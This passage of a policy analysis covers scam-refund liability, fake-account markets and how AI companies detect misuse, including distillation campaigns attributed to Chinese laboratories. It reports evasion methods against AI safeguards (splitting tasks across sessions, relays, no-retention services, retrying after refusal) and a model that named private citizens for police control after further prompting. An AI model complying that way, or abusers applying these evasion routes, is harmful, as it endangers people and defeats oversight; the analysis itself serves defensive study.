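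European customers bore 38 percent of card fraud losses in 2024, but about 85 percent of fraud losses on bank transfers. A bank has less to gain from questioning a payment if it doesn't have to refund a customer who was tricked into making it.

In October 2024, Britain began requiring banks and other payment firms to refund most consumers who are tricked into authorising a payment to a scammer, up to £85,000 per claim. The firm that received the money pays half. Under the earlier voluntary code, some firms already refunded many of their own customers, but receiving firms paid little when stolen money arrived in their customers' accounts, including those of money mules, who pass it on for criminals.

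The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) introduced the rule and commissioned an assessment of its first year. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) estimates that losses to domestic consumer scams were 21 percent lower than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. Losses per £1 million sent fell from £181 to £116.

All firms came under the rule at once, so the evaluators had no unaffected group for comparison and looked at which firms improved most. The five that had received the most scam money relative to their size cut that rate by 52 to 94 percent. Among the five with the lowest rates, the largest cut was 23 percent, and some made no cut. One would expect this pattern if liability caused the cuts, although firms with unusually high fraud might have improved anyway.

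Having to pay refunds motivated firms much more than appearing in a public ranking of fraud records. One firm said in an interview that the prospect of refunds had led its chief executive to order a review of its controls. It then built new scoring models and began holding risky payments to examine them, and its losses were about half what it had forecast. The regulator had also been publishing each large firm's fraud record since October 2023, but Frontier Economics found little sign that this changed how firms fought fraud.

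Some scams moved to payments abroad, which the rule does not cover. Losses on those payments rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the rule caused all of that increase, the net reduction in fraud would be £34 million a year, less than the £44 million to £56 million that firms spent on extra controls and administration. That is close to a worst case, because most of the increase may have other causes and the £73 million reduction leaves out scams that victims took more than six months to report. If those scams fell at the same rate, including them would raise that reduction to £91 million.

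Scams that sent money to cryptocurrency exchanges grew too, from about £59 million to £153 million. They had been growing since early 2023, before the regulator settled the rule, and the £73 million estimate already takes most of them into account.

UK Finance reports that authorised scam losses rose 19 percent in 2025, which does not necessarily contradict the reduction. UK Finance counts a scam in the year the bank closes the case, whereas the evaluation counts it when the money was sent. Victims of investment scams take up to 18 months on average to report them, so many of the 2025 cases began before the rule. Because of this delay, it is also too early to tell whether the rule reduced investment scams, which cause the largest losses.

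Critics of refunds worry that protected customers will be careless. The PSR (2026) reports that firms repaid 88 percent of eligible losses in the first 18 months, or £316 million, and rejected only 3 percent of claims for carelessness. The low rejection rate is weak evidence that customers stayed careful, because firms told the evaluators that carelessness was hard to establish. But only 24 percent of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew about the rule, so it is unlikely to have made most customers less careful.

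### What an AI company does not find out

Bank fraud teams can learn from their mistakes because victims complain to the bank. An AI company has the same advantage when someone uses a stolen card or API key. The owner sees the charge and disputes it, and the company can trace the account and study how it was used. The company also loses money, because nobody will pay for the computing time it supplied. Card fraud controls should transfer well to this type of abuse.

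A scammer who pays their own bill leaves no such trail. A financial adviser and a criminal could each ask a model for 500 friendly messages about an investment, and the messages could be identical. If it is a scam, the victims will complain to their banks, perhaps a year and a half later. Staff at the AI company can review the accounts that its monitoring flagged and estimate how many were abusive, but it is much harder to estimate how many abusive accounts the monitoring missed.

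Authorised scams are therefore a better comparison for this kind of API abuse than stolen cards. In both the scams and the API abuse, an apparently legitimate customer makes an apparently normal request, and the harm depends on facts outside the system. Banks found these scams harder to stop than card theft, even though customers eventually reported them. An AI company without such reports should expect its detection to improve more slowly, and a method of abuse that gets past its monitoring may keep working for longer.

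Other companies could supply some of the missing information. UK Finance and a large online platform tested whether sharing intelligence would improve the screening of adverts, and detection of fraudulent adverts rose by 30 percent. Banks could likewise give an AI company the text of confirmed scams to compare with any recent traffic it still has on record.

An AI company would have a stronger reason to arrange this if it had to pay for the harm. At present it loses money on unpaid use but earns money from scammers who pay. Social platforms are in a similar position. According to UK Finance, 66 percent of authorised scam cases in Britain start online, yet only banks must refund the victims. Banks have an interest in arguing that others should share the bill, but the results of the British refund rule support that argument.

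AI companies already ban scammers whose victims they don't have to compensate, and some British banks refunded customers before the law required it, so liability is not the only motive. A similar liability rule would also be hard to write for AI. The regulator could divide the loss from a bank transfer between two banks because each transfer has one sender and one recipient, but a scam may combine messages from several models with an advert and a phone call, and usually no record connects a particular model's answer to the money the victim lost.

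## How much do bans achieve when new accounts are for sale?

A ban costs an abuser the price of another account, which has usually been between a few cents and a dollar in the markets researchers have tracked since 2012. Banning accounts one at a time seems to have had little effect on account sellers. Removing millions of accounts at once hurt sellers badly, but only for a couple of weeks. Prices rose only when a platform made new accounts more expensive to create.

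### The market for Twitter accounts

In *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts*, Thomas, McCoy and colleagues (2013) describe buying 121,027 fake Twitter accounts from 27 sellers over ten months, with Twitter's permission. SC Magazine's *Twitter accounts created to spread spam, malware are easy to create* reports a total cost of just under $5,000, while Krebs on Security (2013) reports just over $5,000. The median price was four cents per account. Sellers delivered 70 percent of orders within a day, and no price increase was larger than three cents.

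Sellers created the accounts automatically, probably through hijacked computers, and the registrations came from 164 countries. The best-equipped seller had about 22,000 network addresses available on a single day, so it lost little when Twitter blocked one.

The sellers also created accounts long before selling them. The typical account was 31 days old at purchase, and one seller's were nearly a year old. Age was a selling point because platforms want stronger evidence before they suspend an established account. At that time Twitter usually acted only after an account had sent spam, which unsold accounts had not yet done. Twitter's ordinary enforcement caught 8 percent of the accounts that the researchers bought and left unused. The rate was 57 percent for accounts from one group of small sellers on a freelance site, who took little care to hide the links between their accounts, and 5 percent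 for accounts from sellers with their own web shops.

Buyers therefore bore most of the cost of an ordinary ban. Many sellers replaced faulty accounts within 48 hours, but after that buyers had to buy new ones.

### Several million suspensions at once

Thomas and colleagues then used their purchases to find the sellers' other accounts. Automatic registration had left patterns. Names and email addresses followed templates, and the software filled in forms at a characteristic speed and skipped things real people do when they join. A real user might match one of these patterns by chance, but few would match them all. The researchers built a classifier that looked for the combination, ran it on a year of registrations and found several million suspicious accounts.

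The researchers estimated the classifier's precision, the share of flagged accounts that are fake, at 99.99 percent by manually checking 200 accounts for each pattern. Its recall, the share of fake accounts that it flags, was 95 percent on the accounts they had bought. Twitter suspended the flagged accounts in growing batches and watched for complaints. Only 0.08 percent asked for reinstatement, and Twitter judged 93 percent of those requests to be fraudulent. That implies about six wrongful suspensions per 100,000, although the figure leaves out anyone who gave up without appealing.

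The classifier was this accurate partly because it was applied to past registrations, which sellers could no longer change. Several sellers changed how they registered new accounts at about the same time in October and again in January, so a company that used the same patterns to screen new customers would have to keep updating them.

Immediately after the last suspensions, the researchers ordered 14,067 more accounts from the ten sellers they thought had the largest stocks. Ninety percent arrived suspended. One seller complained that everybody's stock was gone, and another temporarily stopped selling Twitter accounts. Two weeks later, 54 percent of another 6,879 accounts arrived suspended, so nearly half worked.

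Asking prices hardly changed, but the effective price of a working account did. A buyer who paid four cents per account, with no refunds, would have spent about 40 cents for each one that worked just after the suspensions and about 9 cents two weeks later. The suspensions destroyed the sellers' stock but did not make new accounts any harder to create.

The benefit to Twitter's users is less clear. In a typical month, the 27 sellers had registered 10 to 20 percent of the accounts that Twitter later flagged as spam, so most of the spam accounts would have remained even if all 27 sellers had disappeared. The researchers tested whether accounts on sale worked, but did not measure how much spam people saw afterwards.

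### Making each account more expensive

Platforms can also make accounts more expensive to open. Twitter accounts with a confirmed email address cost an average of 4.7 cents, compared with 3 cents for those without one. That is a 56 percent increase, but less than two cents per account.

A **CAPTCHA** is a puzzle, such as reading distorted letters, that people can solve more easily than software. *Re: CAPTCHAs* (2010), by Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues, studied the businesses that solve these puzzles for a fee, using software or paid workers, and argued for judging CAPTCHAs in purely economic terms. A puzzle protects a service only when solving it costs more than an abuser gains by getting past it. *Economics of CAPTCHA* (2010), a blog post about the study, quotes its conclusion that CAPTCHAs add friction to an abuser's business and become less effective over time.

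CAPTCHAs hindered account sellers to varying degrees. On Twitter, 92 percent of sellers' registration attempts failed when they met a CAPTCHA, but the sellers kept trying and registered thousands of accounts. In a later study of Google accounts, sellers solved 96 percent of the puzzles, which suggests that people were solving them. Human solvers charged 70 cents per thousand puzzles at the time. Krebs on Security (2012) predicted that CAPTCHAs would not stop automated sign-ups while people were willing to solve them for pennies a day.

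Phone checks, in which a new user enters a code sent by text message, raise the price much more. Sellers in the Twitter study advertised Facebook accounts for 10 cents without a phone check and for 45 cents to $1.50 with one. *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse* (Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues, 2014) examined the market for phone-verified Google accounts, which cost between 8.5 and 50 cents. Google disabled 68 percent of the first 2,217 accounts the researchers bought within a month of purchase. At that rate, a buyer would have paid about three times the asking price for each account that lasted a month.

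During the study, the price fell by 30 to 40 percent. *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* links the fall to free internet phone numbers and to short-lived numbers from India and Indonesia. Google then blocked or restricted numbers from the phone companies that abusers used most, and the price returned to its earlier level. When the researchers bought another 2,478 accounts three months later, the share that relied on one internet phone company had dropped from 80 to 12 percent. Sellers had found other suppliers, including some that Google had not seen before, and were using each number as often as Google allowed.

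Google could do this because ten phone companies, out of more than 1,000 that abusers used, accounted for half of the abusive accounts. At the worst of the ten, only 41 percent of verifications came from legitimate users, so restricting it affected relatively few of them. At the next seven, the share was 91 to 99 percent, so blocking any of those companies completely would have mostly affected legitimate users.

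The Google restrictions raised the asking price of accounts but the Twitter suspensions did not, probably because only the restrictions made new accounts more expensive to produce. A fall in the price was also an early sign that Google's phone checks were failing. An AI company could track the price of its own accounts to detect similar failures in its defences.

### What a phone check costs an abuser now

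The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) introduced an index, covering more than 500 platforms, of what sellers charge to receive a verification text for a buyer. These prices cover only the phone check, so a finished account may cost more.

| Phone verification, July 2024 to July 2025 | Average price |
|---|---|
| Japan, all platforms | $4.93 |
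| Australia, all platforms | $3.24 |
| United States, all platforms | $0.26 |
| United Kingdom, all platforms | $0.10 |
| Russia, all platforms | $0.08 |
| WhatsApp, all countries | $1.02 |
| Telegram, all countries | $0.89 |
| Amazon, all countries | $0.12 |
| TikTok and LinkedIn, all countries | $0.11 |
| X and Instagram, all countries | $0.10 |
| Meta, Grindr and Shopify, all countries | $0.08 |

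Buyers can end up spending more than the listed price because many verifications fail. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one large seller's numbers worked 21 percent of the time and another's worked more than 90 percent of the time. A buyer who paid for every failure at the first seller would spend nearly five times the listed price per success. Much of the difference came from the type of number. Platforms can often recognise and block cheap virtual numbers, while a number from a physical SIM card looks like any other customer's.

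Verifications are expensive in Japan and Australia because of the price of SIM cards and rules that require photo identification. On most platforms, though, a buyer can use a number from a country where they are cheap and post about any other country. WhatsApp and Telegram show the phone number, so an operation aimed at one country needs local numbers. Before national elections, the price of these numbers rose by an average of 15 percent for WhatsApp and 12 percent for Telegram. An AI company could refuse numbers from countries it does not serve, but American and British numbers are also cheap. An American verification costs 26 cents, about as much as five short exchanges with Claude Fable 5.2.

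Sellers can also use one SIM card on hundreds of platforms. They recover its cost from popular services such as Facebook and earn extra from the rest. If an AI company adds a phone check, sellers can pass it with cards they have already paid for.

National laws can remove part of the supply. After Russia banned registration on behalf of third parties, sellers stopped offering Russian numbers in September 2025 but kept selling numbers from other countries. Britain has passed a law against SIM farms, the banks of SIM cards that supply this market. Once it takes effect, the index should show whether prices respond.

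### The arithmetic of a ban

An account's price matters less to an abuser than how much use they get from it. Suppose an account costs *a* to buy and *s* to set up, including the buyer's time, and makes *q* requests before the company bans it. Enforcement then adds this much to the cost of each request:

(*a* + *s*) / *q*

In an example with invented numbers, an account costs $3 to buy and $2 to set up, and makes 100 requests an hour for ten hours before the ban.

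| Invented example | Price (*a*) | Set-up (*s*) | Requests before ban (*q*) | Added cost per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $3 | $2 | 1,000 | 0.5 cents |
| Account price doubles | $6 | $2 | 1,000 | 0.8 cents |
| Price doubles and detection time halves | $6 | $2 | 500 | 1.6 cents |

Doubling the price raises the added cost by 60 percent, because the set-up cost stays the same. Halving the time to detection then doubles the added cost, because the abuser has to recover both costs from half as many requests. Halving the detection time alone would have made the added cost 1 cent. Faster detection therefore raises the added cost more than an equal proportional rise in the account price, and a company has more direct control over it. The gain shrinks if abusers respond by making each account look more ordinary, since that may delay detection.

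Accounts that don't work when delivered raise the effective price of those that do. If half the accounts in an order don't work and the seller gives no refunds, each working account costs 2*a*, twice the seller's price. Twitter's mass suspension raised buyers' costs in this way even though sellers kept their prices the same.

An abuser who pays Fable's list price spends just under 5 cents on a short exchange, and the bans in this example raise that cost by about a tenth at first and about a third after both changes. For someone who pays with stolen cards, bans may be most of the cost. Replacing the 5,380 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic traced to one laboratory would cost only $26,900 at $5 each. Bans would become a serious expense for such a laboratory only if they came so quickly that it needed many times more accounts.

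Someone who needs only ten answers pays $5 once, whether the ban comes after 1,000 requests or 500.

### What made bans last

Closing accounts quickly has the clearest effect, because an account that the company closes before its first use is worth nothing to the buyer. Meta reports in its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* that it blocks millions of attempts to create fake Facebook accounts every day and detects millions more fake accounts, often within minutes of their creation. Thomas and colleagues concluded that Twitter needed to screen accounts at registration for a lasting effect.

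Removing accounts in batches also gives sellers less time to adapt. When accounts disappear one by one, a seller can restock gradually and may work out what gave each of them away. The Twitter suspensions wiped out months of stock before the sellers could react. But accounts keep working while a company assembles a batch. That did little harm in Twitter's case for accounts that were still unsold. An AI company that finds someone using its model to hack a hospital should close that account at once, even if this warns the operator that their other accounts are at risk.

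Bans also last longer when they target something that many accounts share. Several Twitter sellers seem to have used the same registration software or resold each other's stock, since the patterns from one seller's accounts also identified accounts from others. One seller's accounts matched the patterns of nine competitors. Google's restrictions targeted phone companies that many accounts shared. In both cases the sellers had to replace a tool or supplier, which takes more effort than opening another account. AI companies can use cross-account detection in the same way.

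Some people keep coming back after their accounts are banned. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes removing about 9,000 accounts and other assets belonging to a terrorist organisation that was trying to re-establish itself on the company's platforms. In October 2026, Meta and 14 other technology companies worked with police from ten countries against scam networks in West Africa, according to Meta's *Leading Tech Companies Join Global Law Enforcement in Major Crackdown* (2026). A joint operation makes it harder for a network to keep operating through its accounts at another company, and police can arrest the people involved. It is too soon to tell whether these networks will rebuild.

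### What the number of bans leaves out

Meta (2026) told a British parliamentary committee that it had acted against about 1.1 billion fake Facebook accounts in the last quarter of 2025. Recent quarterly totals had ranged from 687 million to 1.4 billion. Annual totals vary even more. PPC Land's *Facebook banned 3.5 billion fake accounts in 2025, VAB analysis finds* (2026) gives 6.5 billion for 2019, 2.62 billion for 2023 and 3.5 billion for 2025, based on Meta's data compiled by a trade body whose members compete with Meta for advertising.

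These totals can't show whether fake accounts became rarer. They exclude attempts Meta blocks at sign-up, so better blocking reduces removals. They also include accounts that break the rules harmlessly, such as a personal profile for a pet. In 2025 Meta removed 10.9 million accounts linked to scam centres in Southeast Asia and the Middle East, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). That is equivalent to about 0.3 percent of the Facebook total, but those accounts probably did far more harm than most of the others.

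Meta also said that it found 99.9 percent of the 1.1 billion accounts before any user reported them, but this share leaves out any accounts that neither its software nor its users detected.

An estimate of how many fakes remain is more useful. In a report on its European practices, Meta (2026) estimated that fakes made up about 4 percent of Facebook's daily active people worldwide in the third quarter of 2025 and 5 percent in the fourth. Removals rose from 692 million to 1.1 billion between those quarters. Abusers probably created many more accounts in the fourth quarter and got some of them through, although rounding may exaggerate the increase from 4 to 5 percent.

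Undetected accounts can also lead a company to overestimate how much its bans add to an abuser's costs. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an abuser buys ten accounts at a total cost of $5 each. The company bans eight of them after 500 requests each and never notices the other two, which make 20,000 requests each. From the banned accounts alone, the company would calculate that enforcement adds 1 cent to the cost of each request. The abuser has spent $50 on 44,000 requests, or about a tenth of a cent each.

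Test purchases give a company some evidence about what it misses. Thomas and colleagues knew that every account they had bought was fake, so they could tell that Twitter's ordinary enforcement caught only 8 percent of the unused ones. An AI company could also buy accounts and count how many its monitoring finds. It would still learn nothing about abusers who create accounts only for their own use.

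## What does monitoring at AI companies catch?

AI companies' monitoring catches operations that repeat the same activity across many accounts, and abusers who describe their work to the model. It has been much less successful at keeping them out. In February 2026, Anthropic accused two Chinese AI laboratories, DeepSeek and Moonshot, of distillation. By that summer, both were sending Anthropic far more requests, according to the company's own counts.

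### From a single request to an investigation

A classifier that checks one request at a time can block an exchange immediately. It works best when the purpose is clear from the text. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a user who wanted help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered how easily the chikungunya virus spreads and evades immunity. Investigators then looked into the sender and found the covert platform for virologists.

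Classifiers are weaker when a user divides the work into harmless-looking pieces. Claude refused nine of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but Anthropic's safeguards performed less consistently once the developer spread small tasks across several sessions. A user may also try again after a refusal. Claude first declined to write a report for a user linked to Chinese public security, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens for the police to control.

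Account-level monitoring gives reviewers a better chance of spotting misuse that is spread across sessions. A group in Yemen that was developing guided rockets, for example, split its work so that no single session revealed the aim. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of which were ordinary civilian science.

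Some customers use "zero data retention" services, which keep no records of their traffic. The virologists' platform used one to hide what its users asked. After Anthropic banned the operator's accounts, those users continued to reach Claude through partners that also kept no records. Legitimate customers have good reasons to want this privacy, but it removes the evidence that account-level monitoring relies on.

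Anthropic also studies use in aggregate, which is less intrusive than reading individual histories. Its Clio system, introduced in December 2024, has a model summarise conversations without private details, group similar ones and describe each group. Anthropic used Clio to find a network of automated accounts that produced spam to manipulate search rankings, although no single conversation broke the rules. Analysts normally see only groups above a minimum size, which protects privacy but makes Clio poorly suited to finding one or two dangerous people.

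Repetition is one of the clearest signs that accounts are working together. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a request that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Thousands of honest customers might send something similar, but when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations aimed at the same narrow skill, they are very unlikely to belong to unrelated customers.

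Human investigators then try to work out who is responsible, often with evidence from outside the company. Anthropic's staff connected about 70 fake news websites to a French advertising agency partly because the sites shared hosting. They began investigating two of the nine influence operations in the same report after outside tips, one from OpenAI and one from researchers who track the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation.

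The company can respond with a warning, a suspension, a demand for identification or a ban. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* lists repeated violations, sign-up from an unsupported country and other breaches of its terms as grounds for a ban. Anthropic also refers some cases to outside bodies. According to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), it made 15,079 reports to the American clearing house for child sexual abuse cases in the first half of 2026. In 84 percent of them, software had matched a file to a known image. As with email filters, recognising a copy is much easier than judging new material.

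### How Anthropic linked 24,000 accounts to three laboratories

Anthropic's February 2026 accusations against three Chinese laboratories involved about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic attributed more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. All three wanted Claude's skill at coding, using software tools and working through long tasks. Anthropic does not sell access in China, so the laboratories reached Claude through relays.

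DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic in identical patterns. Anthropic thinks the operator was spreading requests across accounts to increase speed and avoid detection, but the coordination also showed that the accounts were connected. Some of the requests asked Claude to grade answers against a marking scheme, which a laboratory can use to train its own model. Others asked for inoffensive replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Investigators used request metadata, the technical information sent with each message, to identify specific researchers at DeepSeek.

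Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of different types, which made its campaign harder to recognise as one operation. Anthropic attributed the campaign to Moonshot through metadata that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic relied on metadata and shared infrastructure, then checked the timing of the traffic against MiniMax's public product plans. In some of the three cases, other companies had seen the same operators on their own platforms.

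Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. While Anthropic was monitoring the campaign, it launched a new Claude model, and within 24 hours MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model. A sudden change like this across accounts that already look related is further evidence that someone controls them centrally, though many honest customers also try a new model on its first day. Companies have little time to respond, because an operator that can change targets in a day can collect a great deal during an investigation that takes weeks.

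The relays made it harder to tell who sent a request. According to Anthropic, one relay managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. If investigators find that two accounts share a payment card, they may have identified the relay but not the customer who sent a particular request.

### The campaigns after February

In a letter to two US senators dated 10 June, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba of a larger campaign, involving more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, a Reuters story carried by Euronext, gives the number of fraudulent accounts as almost 25,000, while *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) gives more than 25,000. According to The Next Web's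 *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*, the operators mainly wanted Claude's abilities in software engineering and multi-step reasoning.

By September, Anthropic had raised its count for Alibaba to 151 million and accused two more labs, Xiaomi and Zhipu, of sending it distillation traffic.

| Laboratory | Period | Exchanges, at least | Fraudulent accounts |
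|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported February 2026 | 150,000 | About 24,000 across DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax |
| Moonshot | Reported February 2026 | 3.4 million | See DeepSeek |
| MiniMax | Reported February 2026 | 13 million | See DeepSeek |
| Xiaomi | 20 days, March and April 2026 | 400,000 | More than 1,500 |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | 151 million | More than 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | 23 million | 5,380 |
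| Zhipu | 17 days, June and July 2026 | 3.4 million | 273 in one part of the campaign |
| DeepSeek | 14 days, July 2026 | 12.1 million | Not given |

If the June count for Alibaba was complete, at least 122 million of its exchanges took place between 6 June and the end of July. That is about 2.2 million a day, compared with 640,000 a day in the period the letter covers. Alternatively, Anthropic may have later attributed older traffic to Alibaba, which would mean the June count missed most of the campaign. Neither explanation suggests that detection had brought the campaign under control.

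Alibaba used two main pools of accounts. When Anthropic banned the first, which had nearly 5,000 accounts, the operators quickly moved their traffic to the second. Some of these accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

DeepSeek and Moonshot had changed their methods by the summer. They forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's answers as their own and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days. Customers ask about many different things, so this traffic was probably less repetitive than the February campaigns, which were exposed partly by their repetition. It is unclear whether the laboratories changed their methods for that reason.

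A lab can also get Claude's answers without sending any requests itself. Anthropic found that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, had bought recorded conversations from firms that collected them from users of third-party apps and routing services. Account monitoring could detect the original users, but they may have done nothing unusual.

Anthropic now tries to attribute suspicious accounts to an organisation so that it can act against all of them together, which resembles Twitter's mass suspensions. It also has Claude summarise its internal reasoning, which makes stolen transcripts less useful for training a rival model even when Anthropic fails to recognise the customer. Safeguards on content have had some effect too. Zhipu tried to copy Claude Fable's hacking skills but gave up because the safeguards spoiled its results. It then switched to an older Claude model and another American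 company's model.

A ban after 13 million exchanges stops further collection, but the laboratory keeps the data it already has. That data still matters because Anthropic's experiments showed that distillation can bring large gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

### Replies and doubts

None of the accused Chinese firms had responded by 20 July, according to the Ukrainian report *Китайці стверджують, що не крали іноземні ШІ технології* (Сизов, 2026). Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters in June, and Chen and Zhang (2026) report in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* that it had not answered the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* either.

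China's Commerce Ministry responded after American officials alleged that Moonshot had built its Kimi K3 model by distillation. It said that the accusations "lack any actual evidence" and that many American companies distil Chinese models, according to a translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*. The ministry also pointed out that Chinese models appear soon after American ones, presumably because this would leave little time for copying. Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that in September the ministry called distillation a neutral and common technique.

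These replies are mostly about whether distillation is acceptable and whether Chinese models depend on it, and they do not explain the fraudulent accounts. The argument about timing is also weaker if a lab can start collecting a model's answers within a day of its release, as MiniMax reportedly did, although training still takes longer.

Independent researchers also have doubts. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that several pointed to a lack of evidence and that some credited Kimi K3's technical innovations. They were responding to the American officials' claims in July, before Anthropic published its account data on Moonshot's summer campaign. But account data can't settle how much a finished model owes to distillation, because a laboratory might collect millions of answers and find most of them useless.

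The evidence that thousands of accounts were coordinated is strong, because it rests on several kinds of signal that are unlikely to coincide by chance. The evidence that they served a particular laboratory is harder to assess, because Anthropic has described the metadata but outsiders can't examine it. Anthropic could also attribute one laboratory's requests to another if both use the same relay. Some laboratories, however, used Claude for internal work. SenseTime, for example, used it to write its distillation software and monitor training. Such requests gave investigators better evidence of how a laboratory used Claude's answers than a shared network address could.

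Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* summarises similar reports from other companies. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect its models' answers and get around its access restrictions. Google described a rise in attempts to extract Gemini's abilities. In 2024, Microsoft's researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. These accounts make the general pattern more credible, but all three companies have commercial reasons to object to distillation. Anthropic also uses the campaigns to argue for tighter controls on chip exports to China, a policy it already supported.

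### What abusers tell the model

Distillation accounts for most of the volume in the published cases, but the threat reports cover a much wider range of misuse. By October 2025 OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks in about 20 months, whose activities included scams, hacking, covert influence operations and attempts by governments to control their populations. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes fraud networks probably based in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. In February 2026 OpenAI reported a network that posed as a dating agency for young men in Indonesia, combining a chatbot with messages that people wrote with ChatGPT's help.

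Abusers often use a model for office work too, and this can expose an entire operation. ChatGPT refused to help a person associated with Chinese law enforcement plan an online campaign against Japan's prime minister, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). The same user asked it to edit status reports that described covert operations against many other targets. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators who asked ChatGPT to polish work reports that revealed how they tried to avoid detection. Iranian propagandists used foreign phone numbers to hide their location from Anthropic, but repeatedly named their employers in conversation.

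Email providers and banks seldom had this kind of evidence. A spam message contains the sales pitch and a card payment contains an amount, but neither shows the plan behind it. The evidence partly makes up for the shortage of complaints from victims. It also skews the published record towards careless operators, because someone who never mentions an employer or a purpose is harder to identify and makes a less interesting case study.

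Outside evidence can confirm what happened after the model responded. Anthropic found a Russian espionage group using Claude in attacks on hotel guests through their wifi, and Microsoft published a report on the same method in July 2026. Anthropic also relied on outside research to judge the reach of influence operations, because it can't follow the material once it leaves Claude. Most of the material drew little or no real engagement, and state media outlets brought the largest real audiences.

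### How long operations ran and whether they returned

Companies seldom publish both the date of an operation's first abusive request and the date of the ban, but Anthropic's September report gives enough detail to compare a few cases.

| Operation | How Anthropic found it | Known activity | After enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data thieves | Not stated | About three weeks on one stolen key | Added measures to detect a return |
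| French-speaking hacktivist | Not stated | A month on stolen keys | Not stated |
| Agency with 70 fake news sites | Its own investigations | At least 11 weeks | Added new detection methods |
| Fake news in Bangladesh | Its own investigations | 29 accounts, length not stated | Expects the operator to try again |
| Political posts in Kenya | Tip from OpenAI | Several sessions | Added new detection methods |
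| Platform for virologists | Blocked request | Length not stated | Operator back within days |

The figure of 11 weeks is a minimum. The fake news sites published nearly identical articles on 11 September 2025, and the report covers only operations that Anthropic disrupted from December onwards. The network had published at least 8,913 articles by December or some later date. Anthropic describes this as an early disruption because few real people had read the articles. That is a reasonable test of harm but a poor measure of how quickly the network was detected.

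Timing mattered more in Moldova, which held a parliamentary election on 28 September 2025. Before the vote, a former editor at a Russian state outlet, who used Claude to write news articles, spread false claims about Moldova's president. The same reasoning implies that Anthropic banned the account at least two months after the vote.

A ban can also come after the abuser has what they need. A consultant used Claude to build software that let Mali's intelligence service monitor about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system runs on the service's own computers with other AI models, so banning the consultant did not stop the surveillance.

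OpenAI has seen operators return too. In October 2025 it reported renewed activity by an influence operation that probably originated in Russia. Its tip about Kenya also concerned an operator who had returned. By the time OpenAI shared the tip, that person was using Claude as well, so a ban at one company had not ended the work. Neither company publishes the share of banned operators who return, and the returning operators they recognise are presumably easier to catch than those who change their habits.

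### What would show how much monitoring misses

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) lists 690,000 banned accounts for the first half of 2025. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million, about 16 times as many. The increase could come from more abuse, better detection or growth in the number of customers. The two totals may also count different things, since the 2025 page describes enforcement of the usage policy and the 2026 page adds breaches of the terms of service and sign-ups from unsupported countries.

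The case studies can't fill this gap because Anthropic chose them as its most notable and novel cases and warns that they are not typical. The transparency page has no estimate of how much abuse monitoring missed and no reference to an outside audit. European law requires some further reporting, but Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only certain features of its chat service.

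A more informative report would give the typical number of requests between an operator's first abusive request and the ban, since that determines how much the abuser gets for the price of an account. It would also give the share of banned operators who return within, for example, 90 days. Reviewers could estimate how much abuse remains by examining a random sample of accounts, including ones no system had flagged. Meta already publishes such an estimate for fake accounts on Facebook.

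Outside tips offer another way to estimate what monitoring misses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's own monitoring finds 90 abusive operations in a year. Other companies and researchers independently report 20, of which the company had already found 12, or 60 percent. If its monitoring catches the same share of all abusive operations, there were 90 ÷ 0.6, or 150, in total, and its monitoring missed 60.

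This method assumes that outsiders are as likely to notice operations the company has caught as ones it has missed. But outsiders and the company probably both notice the largest and clumsiest operations, so the number missed would be higher than 60. An auditor could reduce this bias by opening test accounts that imitate different kinds of abuse, including quiet ones, and counting how many the company finds and how many requests each makes before it is found.

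## What can rate limits do?

Rate limits slow bulk abuse and contain the damage from a stolen key, but they do little to stop someone who needs only a few answers. An operator with thousands of accounts can also carry out bulk abuse while staying within the limit on each one. In the campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba in June 2026, the accounts averaged 26 requests a day each.

### How the limits work

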